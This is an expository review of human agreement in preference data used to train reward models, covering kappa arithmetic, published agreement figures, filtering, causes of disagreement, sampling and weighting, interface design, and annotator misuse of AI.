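### What 73 per cent agreement could mean

Two annotators who each pick A half the time would agree on 50 per cent of pairs by chance. If they agree on 73 per cent, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

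They might be making mistakes. Say every pair has a truly better reply, each annotator finds it with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

Each annotator is therefore right with probability p ≈ 0.84. The majority of three such annotators is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 93 per cent. A developer in this situation should buy more labels per pair.

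Annotators may also disagree without anyone making a mistake. On each pair, 84 per cent of people might prefer one reply and 16 per cent the other, and all of them would give the same answer if asked again. Two people picked at random then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², which is again 73 per cent. The majority of three still matches the larger group 93 per cent of the time, but any vote it overrides is now a real preference rather than a mistake.

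A reward model learns the same reward gap in both cases, because 84 of every 100 labels favour one reply. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap is about 1.66, the natural logarithm of 0.84/0.16.

Giving annotators the same items again distinguishes random errors from settled views. Annotators will match their own earlier labels on 73 per cent of pairs if they make fresh errors each time, and on 100 per cent if their views are settled. An annotator who misreads the instructions in the same way every time will also match on 100 per cent.

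In a third case, the disagreement is concentrated in some of the pairs. If everyone agrees on 46 per cent of pairs and people split evenly on the rest, agreement is again 73 per cent. Extra labels would then be useless, because the majority of three labels on an evenly split pair is as random as a single label. OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), allows a rough test. Single annotators agreed with the researchers 72 per cent of the time, and the majority of three agreed with them 77 per cent. If the researchers were about as accurate as the annotators, agreement would rise to 78 per cent with either independent errors or a stable split on every pair. It would not rise at all if the disagreement were completely concentrated in evenly split pairs. The result is therefore evidence against the third case but doesn't distinguish between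 the other two.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same reply in only 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons, so settled differences of taste can't explain all the disagreement in such data. The conflicting scores in PRISM and PluriHarms also suggest this. In the 2026 study, people repeated 34 of 46 preferences that were strong the first time (73.9 per cent) and 17 of 29 that were slight (58.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers kept only the strong preferences for testing models.

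### Published agreement figures

The oldest agreement figures, from OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), are low, partly because annotators picked the best of four texts, so chance agreement was only 25 per cent. An annotator and a researcher agreed 38 per cent of the time on summaries and 44 per cent of the time on a sentiment task.

In the 2020 summarisation work, annotators chose between two summaries and agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time. On a subset that the researchers also labelled, annotators agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time. The figures involving researchers exclude cases where either person was indifferent, which probably raised them. Agreement depended heavily on difficulty, ranging from about 65 per cent for the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons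 to about 85 per cent for the best on the easiest.

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reported 72.6 per cent agreement among the annotators who made the training data. A second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time, so screening annotators doesn't guarantee higher agreement.

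Agreement was lower in Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63 per cent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers on some 320 comparisons, and describes this as poor. The company had deliberately let workers use their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful", and had selected them for the quality of their writing and conversation, not for agreement. The reward model trained on the workers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more than the workers did, which can happen when a model averages out many people's mistakes or quirks.

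Newer datasets cover more kinds of judgment. The benchmarks *RMB* (2024) and *HREF* (2024) compare automatic judges with people. Annotators for *Omni-Reward* (2025) compared outputs against a written criterion supplied with each item. Three of the four 2026 figures come from *STATe-of-Thoughts*, on persuasive arguments; *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, on the look of images; and *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. The fourth comes from Jha's *Whose Gold?*, which reanalyzes MultiPref, a public dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers compared each pair of replies. Fleiss' kappa, in the table, is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

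| Source | Judgment and design | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *RMB* | Which reply is more helpful, or less harmful; student annotators | 70% on helpfulness, 86% on harmlessness |
| *HREF* | Which reply follows the instruction better; four annotators per pair | 67.0% on average, from 59.5% to 74.3% by task |
| *Omni-Reward* | Which output better meets a written criterion; a small group of PhD students | Alpha 0.701; the team also dropped 15% of items for lack of consensus |
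| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Which argument is more persuasive | 56.0% between pairs of people |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | Which image is better; five annotators | Fleiss' kappa 0.373 for comparisons, 0.306 for ratings converted into comparisons |
| *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* | Quality of a reply in conversation; five annotators | All five agree on about 25% of items |
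| Jha | Which MultiPref reply is better, ties allowed; two experts | The experts disagree on 50.1% of pairs |

These figures don't show whether agreement has risen or fallen over the years, because no two rows use the same task and measure. Unanimity among five people is a particularly strict test. In the example above, any two annotators agree on 73 per cent of pairs, but five annotators would all agree on only 42 per cent.

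Claims that a model agrees with people better than people agree with each other can be misleading when they compare the model with a majority, because a majority is steadier than any one of its members. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model matched the human majority 72.0 per cent of the time, while individuals agreed with each other 56.0 per cent of the time. The paper also makes a fairer comparison, in which the model replaces one person and both are compared with the same remaining annotators. The model did at least as well as the person it replaced in 84.1 per cent of these comparisons.

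### Agreement after filtering

Some of the highest published agreement figures come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, which Lambert describes as the largest recent human preference data released for models. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people compare each pair of replies on a scale from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. The weighted kappa of the raw answers was 0.489. They then kept the three closest answers for each pair and dropped the 10 per cent of pairs where these were still more than two points apart. No annotator changed an answer, but kappa rose to 0.843, and then to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero.

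In an extreme case, if five people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three will always match, and keeping only three who match gives 100 per cent agreement on every pair. The HelpSteer2 annotators were certainly not tossing coins, and a wider scale with fewer people per item weakens the effect, but the agreement figure of 0.878 still reflects the filter as well as the annotators.

The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, has a kappa of 0.890. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons for it from over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, and they credit the kappa to strict recruitment, quality control and this same filtering. Comparing 0.890 with OpenAI's 72 per cent, or with the unfiltered 0.489, does not show that annotators have improved.

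Filtering can still be a sensible way to prepare training data. The HelpSteer2 researchers accept that annotators may disagree because of taste as well as misunderstanding, and they chose their threshold to balance keeping data against reducing noise. But a kappa calculated after filtering misleads readers who take it as evidence of how far people agreed.

### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual annotators' labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 from before filtering, and calculated weighted kappas of 0.268 and 0.389. They then identified the pairs on which annotators preferred different replies, leaving out those where everyone had only a slight preference or none. The remaining pairs made up 39 per cent of MultiPref and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2.

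The researchers read 100 such pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then classified 50 more pairs from each, and could assign several causes to a pair. Length was the most common cause, contributing to disagreement in 38 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. When someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one reply ran to 356 words and the other to 53. Formatting played a part in 20 and 32 per cent of pairs respectively, and vague requests in 20 and 22 per cent. One user had asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One reply described the server, and the other displayed a command prompt for the user to type into. In MultiPref, annotators disagreed over which of two refusals was better in 20 per cent of pairs. Factual mistakes and other faults in the replies played a part in 14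 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

The paper concludes that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error. The causes it lists are plausible, but the method favours that conclusion. All ten causes describe features of the request or the replies, and none covers careless clicks. The one called "errors" refers to the model's errors, which one annotator may notice and another miss. A researcher looking for a sensible reason why two people might differ over a long reply and a short one will nearly always find one, whether or not it influenced the annotators. Classifying pairs on which everyone agreed would be a useful check. If 40 per cent of those also differ noticeably in length, length explains much less of the disagreement. Agreement among those who classified the disagreements was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

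### Noise, legitimate difference or unclear instructions

Researchers who build reward models usually treat disagreement as noise, meaning wrong labels that hide a right one. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97 per cent of the labels in Anthropic's helpful-harmless data are noisy. That looks too high for a rate of independent mistakes. If 39 per cent of the labels were wrong, someone who was always right would agree with only 61 per cent of them. Anthropic's researchers agreed with about 63 per cent, so they would have had to be right almost every time, yet OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time. *CleanRM* (2026) also uses the term noise, but notes that both choices can be reasonable when one reply is more practical and the other more sympathetic. The best evidence for the noise view is that people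 contradict themselves. They repeat their own choices 68 per cent of the time, so much of the disagreement could come from slips and passing moods.

The opposite view is that much disagreement is legitimate and worth keeping. Barbara Plank, a researcher in language processing, introduced the term "human label variation" for it in 2022, and Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty had made a similar case in 2015. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) go further and argue that developers should preserve such variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*), not only because it can improve a model. They distinguish it from error by the reason for the label, so a misread instruction or a slip of the mouse counts as an error, but a different weighing of tact against brevity does not. They want developers to recruit annotators who reflect the target population and to release each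 person's labels. When a system must give one answer, they suggest recording the dissent, as courts do with minority opinions.

They rely largely on evidence from Zhang and colleagues, which has the weakness described above. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that telling variation from error remains difficult in practice. The stable differences between people that Chew and colleagues modelled would be stronger support, but few datasets make it possible to measure them.

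Disagreement can also mean that the question was unclear. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65 per cent of the time when they gave a single overall preference, but 69.00 per cent on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety when they judged the two separately. Some of the original disagreement must have been about how to trade one quality against the other. Anthropic found that workers who were trying to provoke harmful replies sometimes became confused and made errors when they also had to pick the least harmful one. OpenAI's researchers agreed on 65 to 80 per cent of summaries when working alone and on about 95 per cent of those they discussed. Discussion can clear up a misreading, but it can also pressure the person in the minority into giving in.

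In HelpSteer2, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified how its guidelines applied to awkward cases. But over the same period, the team also began keeping only the three closest annotations and removed annotators who often disagreed with others, so we cannot tell how much the clearer guidelines contributed. By the end, the vendor and the researchers had excluded about half of all annotations.

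Better instructions do not guarantee good labels. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a dataset with detailed guidelines and explicit rules for borderline cases. The dataset's creators still collected five judgments per item because they considered single labels unreliable. Instructions can also produce agreement by changing what the label measures. Telling annotators always to choose the shorter reply would bring kappa close to 1, but the labels would only show which reply was shorter.

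The three explanations can all be true of the same file, as several researchers now say. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that some disagreement is of no interest and criticises the practice of keeping every label for that reason, but it also rejects the idea that labels on subjective questions are arbitrary. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not classify variation as noise or signal in advance, and this approach seems right for auditors too. On present evidence, unclear questions account for some of the disagreement and unstable answers for much more. The share that reflects settled differences of opinion is unknown for nearly every public preference dataset.

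### Divided pairs in reward models and rankings

Ideally, a reward model would give two replies similar scores when people are split over them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One was trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap between its scores for the two replies averaged 1.57 points on pairs where the annotators agreed, still 1.34 on pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite replies, and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

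Training Bradley–Terry models on every individual label instead of majority votes made little difference to how well they recognized disagreement. In theory it should help, because a majority vote discards the split before the model can learn it, while the Bradley–Terry formula gives an evenly split pair a score gap of zero. The researchers measured how often a model's scores marked a divided pair as more doubtful than an agreed one, where 0.5 is chance. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 with both kinds of training.

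A reward model that predicts both a mean and a variance for each reply did better. The mean represents how much people like the reply, and the variance represents how much they differ. On MultiPref, this model scored 0.615 at spotting divided pairs and was as good as the ordinary model at predicting individual choices (66.4 per cent against 66.3). The best result on HelpSteer2 was 0.648. A model at that level would still misjudge many pairs.

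Language models used as judges have the same fault. On MultiPref, a widely used judging prompt produced a winner for 73.1 per cent of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8 per cent of the pairs on which they disagreed. When annotators were split between a reply that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68 per cent of the time and refusal 18 per cent. A developer whose model refuses such requests as a matter of policy would score lower for a choice that many people support.

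Disagreement between annotators tends to average out in rankings. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners on 9.2 per cent of these pairs, yet ranked the six models in the same order. This was partly luck, since two of the models were only 0.8 percentage points apart. Jha calculates that changing the group of annotators would have an 86 per cent chance of altering the order of ten models spread over the same range, and would almost certainly alter the order of twenty.

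### Experiments with noisy labels

Researchers usually measure the effect of bad labels by deliberately corrupting some of the labels in a dataset and training a reward model on the result. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) follows what it calls the standard protocol of swapping the chosen and rejected replies in a fixed share of randomly selected pairs.

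Reward models tolerate random noise in their training labels surprisingly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the labels with random ones and tested the models on RewardBench, a set of reply pairs in which the better reply is known.

| Share of random labels | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.757 |
| 100% | 0.532 |

The model's RewardBench score fell by less than nine percentage points when half the labels were meaningless. But RewardBench is dated. The HelpSteer3 researchers stopped using it because the best models score above 95 per cent and because the formatting of some answers reveals which one is supposed to win.

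Random errors are also the least harmful kind, since errors that consistently favor one type of reply don't cancel out. *CleanRM* points out that real noise varies from pair to pair, and is low when one reply plainly breaks an instruction and much higher when annotators have to weigh one quality against another.

Evidence on whether to remove doubtful pairs is mixed. In a simulation with a known reward function, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that noisier comparisons led to worse decisions, and it suggests that filtering out ambiguous pairs may be necessary. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted pairs from Anthropic's data into robust, ambiguous and non-robust, and reward models learned faster and generalised better from the robust ones. By contrast, OpenAI's summarisation team found in 2020 that its attempts at filtering generally made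 reward models less accurate. Labels that annotators were unsure about were less useful than confident ones but still better than nothing, and leaving out workers with poor agreement didn't help.

The results may be compatible, because filtering removes information along with noise, and whether it helps depends on how much data is left and how good it is. HelpSteer2 shows that a small, heavily filtered dataset can work. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on its roughly 10,000 pairs scored 88.8 per cent on RewardBench, against 73.9 per cent after training on Anthropic's much larger dataset. But HelpSteer2 also had replies from stronger models and used ratings instead of choices, so the gap can't be attributed to filtering alone.

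Most of these experiments score a reward model by how often it picks the reply labeled better in the test data. This score doesn't penalize a model for being as certain about a pair that divided annotators as about one they agreed on unanimously, so the results can't show what a developer loses by discarding the minority's labels.

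## Errors from the choice of annotators and the design of the task

A developer can keep a minority's labels only if some members of that minority did the labelling. The total survey error framework classes a failure to include them as an error of representation. Measurement errors arise while annotators are labelling, and can come from faults in the labelling interface.

### Who could take part, who did and who stayed

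Statisticians call gaps in a survey's list coverage error, the luck of the draw sampling error, and refusals or drop-outs nonresponse.

Labelling projects usually recruit annotators from a crowdwork platform's membership or a vendor's roster. People on these lists choose whether to take an advertised task, rather than being selected at random. In their short course, Eckman and colleagues describe crowdworkers as younger and better educated than the general population, with lower incomes and more time spent at home and alone.

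Such differences distort a result only if they go together with different answers. For an average or a percentage:

bias = Cov(p, y) / p̄

Here y is a person's answer, p is that person's probability of taking part, and p̄ is the average of p. The covariance, Cov, measures how much p and y vary together. Suppose half the public likes chatty replies, and 6 per cent of them would take the job, compared with 2 per cent of everyone else. Then p̄ is 0.04, the covariance is 0.01 and the bias is 0.25, so people who like chatty replies make up 75 per cent of the annotators instead of 50. If 4 per cent of each half took the job, the bias would be zero, even though 96 per cent of the public did not take part.

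Samples of volunteers can therefore be quite good. The course cites a 2016 comparison by the Pew Research Center, in which the best volunteer sample differed from 20 benchmark figures by an average of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for Pew's own randomly recruited panel. Pew could measure these errors because it had benchmarks. Preference data lacks them, since no census records, for example, how many people prefer short answers.

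In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) could observe nonresponse in a labelling task unusually clearly. They invited 3,187 people who had answered a short survey a week earlier, and only 1,230 (39 per cent) did the labelling. The researchers filled the remaining places with people who had not taken the survey.

Developers also create nonresponse when they remove annotators. The HelpSteer2 team dropped people who often disagreed with the others, so an annotator's chance of staying in the data depended directly on their answers. This may be the right way to remove careless workers, but it produces the covariance in the formula.

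### PRISM's sample

PRISM has one of the better-documented samples. Kirk and colleagues recruited its 1,500 participants in late 2023 from Prolific, a platform for online studies, and paid them £9 an hour. They matched the United Kingdom and United States samples to simplified census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. They needed at least 300 people in each country for a statistical guarantee of representativeness. The samples still differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the team corrected only part of the difference.

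Prolific's members in other countries are mostly in Europe and North America. To stop those regions from dominating, the team ran 33 country studies, with quotas that allotted each region a similar number of participants. It also balanced the sexes where it could. The team opened a study in any country with more than one eligible worker, so in some countries it may have had only a handful of people to recruit from. The participants were born in 75 countries, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample still skews white, Western and educated. It also contains only English speakers, and 84 per cent of them had already used a language model, either directly or inside another product.

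Because participants wrote their own prompts, the choice of participants also affected which questions were asked. Older participants asked more about elections and travel than younger ones did, and women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did.

The team also tested how much the choice of participants matters. It had random groups of participants choose one model by average rating, then measured how much various parts of the population liked that model. Groups of 10 or 20 chose badly more often than groups of 100. In the American sample, 100 men made a worse choice for the population as a whole than a representative group of 100 did. However, 100 white participants made a better choice for the whole population than the representative group, and a worse one for people who were not white, perhaps because a sample taken entirely from the majority identifies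 the majority's favourite more precisely. An auditor who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white sample to the representative one.

### Larger collections

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is much larger. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers don't call it representative, a word they reserve for a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same countries, which the polling company YouGov also matched on education and region. *PLURAL* (2026) criticises PRISM as heavily Western and too small for training models on particular countries. Its own multi-country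 dataset has about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil, fewer than Community Alignment has for either.

The YouGov survey revealed a coverage problem that better recruitment can't solve. Participants chose among replies that the researchers had selected to express different values, and people in every country differed widely in their choices. The researchers then asked 21 language models the same questions. When they drew four replies from a model, the usual maximum on an annotator's screen, 60 to 80 per cent of the sets had no reply that leaned towards traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first, so an annotator who wanted such a reply could not have chosen it. Asking the model to write four replies with diverse values at once raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15 to 60 per cent. An auditor should therefore check the range of replies as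 well as the range of annotators.

For evaluation data, the largest effort of this kind seems to be HUMAINE. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the US in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity, politics and country, had them compare 28 models, and weighted the results to the census. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. Census weights also can't add people who never join Prolific to the sample. By June 2026, Prolific had extended the comparison to 51 models.

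### Weighting

Suppose a developer wants the opinion of a population that is half group A and half group B, but 800 of its 1,000 annotators belong to A. Each annotator supplies one label, and 70 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B prefer response 1. The raw result is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40, or 64 per cent. To correct it, a statistician weights each label by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each label from A gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each label from B a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the weighted result is 55 per cent.

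The correction costs precision, because the result now depends heavily on 200 people. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted labels that would be as informative is:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640

Weighting leaves the developer's 1,000 labels with only as much information as 640, but it still reduces the mean squared error from about 83 to about 4. The raw figure has a bias of 9 points, which contributes 81 to its mean squared error, and sampling variance adds about 2. The weighted figure has no bias in this example and a variance of about 4.

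Weighting assumes that members of B who do online labelling resemble members who don't. If B as a whole preferred response 1 only 20 per cent of the time, the true figure would be 45 per cent and the weighted figure would still be 10 points too high. Weighting also cannot help a group with no annotators, because calculating its weight would require dividing by zero.

Survey statisticians weight responses to estimate a percentage. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked whether weighting also helps when the labels are used to train a model. They took 3,000 tweets, each with 15 yes-or-no labels for offensive language and 15 for hate speech. For each tweet, they drew 12 of the 15 labels and calculated the share that said yes. They then invented a population in which half the people (type A) were less likely to say yes than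 that share and half (type B) were more likely, in both cases by 5 to 30 percentage points.

A balanced dataset had simulated labels from six A's and six B's per tweet. A skewed one kept the six A's and only three B's, and another had nine A's and three B's. PAIR, their correction, copies labels from the under-represented group until the proportions match the population. In the 6–3 dataset it copied each B label once, which made six of each. (The copies contain no new information. By the formula above, the 12 rows are worth eight independent labels.)

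The researchers trained a small text classifier on each dataset and compared its predicted probabilities with the share of annotators who had called each tweet offensive. With skewed labels, the predictions moved further from those shares as the gap between A and B grew. With PAIR, they stayed about as close to the shares as with balanced labels. But F1, a common score for yes-or-no answers, hardly differed between datasets. A developer who tested only whether the classifier gave the right answer would not have noticed the skewed sample. The usual tests of reward models have the same limitation.

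The correction had no clear benefit for hate speech, which was much rarer, probably partly because of how the simulation was designed. If 5 per cent of people call a tweet hateful and the two types differ from that by 20 points, type B calls it hateful 25 per cent of the time, but type A's rate can't go below zero. The balanced dataset then averages 12.5 per cent and the skewed 6–3 dataset 8.3 per cent, which is closer to the original 5. On tweets where opinion was almost evenly split, so that neither type's rate was limited in this way, PAIR improved calibration for hate speech too.

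The simulation is a favourable case, because group membership was the only reason annotators differed and the researchers knew everyone's group. In practice, weighting removes bias only if it uses characteristics related to the labels. HUMAINE's results suggest that age would be a better choice than ethnicity for general chat in Britain and America. Annotators also have to report their characteristics truthfully, and Eckman and colleagues note that some don't.

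### Many labels from few people

Labels from one annotator tend to resemble each other. A strict annotator marks many replies as harmful and a lenient one marks few, so the 500th label from the same person adds less to an estimate than a first label from somebody new. Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview several people in one street, and they measure it with the design effect:

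design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labels per annotator and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same annotator. If 20 annotators give 500 labels each and ρ is only 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98. The 10,000 labels then estimate a rate about as precisely as 10,000/10.98, or 911, labels from 911 different people would. However many labels these 20 annotators give, the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.02, or 1,000.

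A correlation of 0.02 is a plausible assumption. When Beck and colleagues planned their experiment, they estimated a design effect of 1.25 from earlier labels of the same kind. If the earlier annotators had labelled ten items each, as the annotators in the experiment did, that design effect would imply a correlation of about 0.028.

Zhang and colleagues list the number of comparisons and annotators for three public preference datasets. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for these counts, assuming a correlation of 0.02 and an equal workload for all annotators.

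| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Average per annotator | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 | about 5,600 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 | about 20,200 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 | about 103,000 |

PRISM would be more than three times as useful as Anthropic's data for estimating a rate, although it has less than a sixth as many comparisons. Real workloads are uneven, which would lower all three figures.

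The design effect matters most in evaluation, because a win rate is an estimated rate. Suppose a company reports that annotators preferred its new model in 55 per cent of 10,000 comparisons. The margin of error would be about 1 percentage point if every comparison came from a different person, but about 3.2 points if 20 people made them all, with the same correlation of 0.02.

The formula applies less directly to a reward model, which learns how choices depend on the text. Each new prompt adds evidence about new text, even when the same person judges it. A habit unrelated to the text, such as favouring the left-hand reply, adds only noise if software randomises which reply appears on the left. But if 6 of 20 annotators strongly prefer bullet points, the reward model learns those 20 people's average preference for bullet points, however many prompts they judge.

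### The design of the screen

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether the layout of a task changes the labels. They randomly assigned 917 American annotators to one of five designs, which all used the same definitions and 3,000 tweets. Annotators in every design judged whether a tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. The researchers then trained classifiers on the labels from each design. The table reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of a classifier's accuracy on items labelled "yes" and its accuracy on items labelled "no". PAIR's simulations later reused the labels from this experiment.

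| Design | Offensive | Hate speech | Balanced accuracy, offensive | Balanced accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
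| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The single screen produced the fewest positive labels for both questions and the least accurate classifier for offensive language. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common design, because it needs the fewest clicks. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, each question got fewer "yes" answers on the second pass than on the first, perhaps because they were tired.

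The effect on the classifiers was modest, at three percentage points or less. Nobody knows which labels were right, so the researchers measured accuracy against a mixture of labels from all five designs. A classifier trained on one design's labels did no better when tested only on labels from that design.

General advice is hard to give because an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, which Kern and colleagues summarise, found the opposite effect. Splitting the questions over two screens lowered the rate of offensive-language labels from 40.0 to about 35 per cent in that experiment, but raised it from 51.6 to nearly 59 per cent in the later one. A developer therefore can't rely on a published estimate to correct for layout, and has to run both versions on some of its own items.

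Eckman and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jacob Beck and others, which found that the order of items also affects how people label them. Survey researchers distinguish assimilation, where a judgment moves towards the previous item, from contrast, where it moves away. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) gives an example of contrast. After several highly subjective texts in a row, one annotator gave the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they might otherwise have received.

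The usual remedy is to shuffle the items separately for each annotator. The effect remains, but it no longer favors or disadvantages the same items every time, so the bias becomes noise. The Estonian team shuffled its texts and thinks the different sequences may explain part of the disagreement between its annotators. Developers can't use this remedy on comparisons later in a chat, because the turns of a conversation can't be shuffled.

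Designers sometimes set up a task to influence how annotators answer. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 people who went through an extra step meant to make them draw on their lived experience with 44 who did the task without it. The average harm rating was 3.12 with the step and 2.78 without it, and ratings of the same item varied more with the step. The step may remove an error if the ratings are meant to capture the reactions of people who know the harm first-hand, but it may add one if they are meant to capture the public's ordinary reaction.

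### Suggested labels

To save time, many developers have an AI system suggest a label and ask a person to check it. Beck and colleagues studied this practice with 2,784 Americans, who checked greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table, a figure attributed to an AI system, and the question "Is this correct?" The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Everyone saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which had wrong suggestions.

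The experiment randomly varied three things: whether annotators who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect, and whether the best 10 per cent of annotators would earn a bonus. Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. Annotators who had to enter the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, as survey research on burdensome follow-up questions would predict. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68 per cent against 66).

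Neither score is impressive, given that someone who rejected every suggestion without looking would have got four out of seven right, or 57 per cent. Annotators caught 82 per cent of the mistyped figures but only 31 per cent of the errors that required understanding the rules to detect. Errors in plausible AI suggestions are likely to be of the second kind, which developers most need people to find.

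People who had expressed sceptical views of AI a week earlier were more accurate than those with favourable views, mainly because they missed fewer errors. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between the groups may be responsible. Annotators who had not taken the attitude survey performed much like the more enthusiastic half of those who had. A developer who recruits annotators in the usual way may therefore get people who are rather trusting of AI.

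Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them. The experiment does give an auditor reason to distrust agreement figures from such tasks, because three annotators who accept the same wrong suggestion will agree perfectly. For preference data, the auditor should ask whether annotators could see an AI system's verdict before giving their own.

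### Annotators who use AI or sabotage the work

Annotators may also consult an AI system without permission. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reported that several contractors who rated and improved ChatGPT's answers had lost their jobs for this. One contractor told Cox that people used AI "all the time" on these projects, which can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Mercor, a company that supplies some of them, said it removes anyone it catches. Contractors who review others' work may not use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. They look instead for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work.

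All of those signs except speed are found in written text. If a contractor asks a chatbot which of two replies is better and clicks on its choice, there is no text to inspect, and the label records the chatbot's preference. If many contractors use the same chatbot, their labels will also agree unusually well.

Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst, and doubted that this made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too. The contractor is roughly right about pairs that many people judge. If 84 per cent of honest annotators prefer reply A and one annotator in a hundred always picks the reply they think is worse, A's share falls only to about 83 per cent. But most prompts in public preference datasets have a single annotator, so if the saboteur is the only person who labels the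 questions about tax, no other labels offset theirs.

Software can also answer in place of people. Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 survey respondents from ten platforms and looked for AI agents, programs that can complete a questionnaire on their own. They flagged 11 to 16 per cent of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 1 per cent or less on the other platforms. The flagged answers were poor and looked more like the output of older scripted bots than of modern chatbots. Differences between the platforms' human respondents explained several times more of the variation in data quality than AI did.

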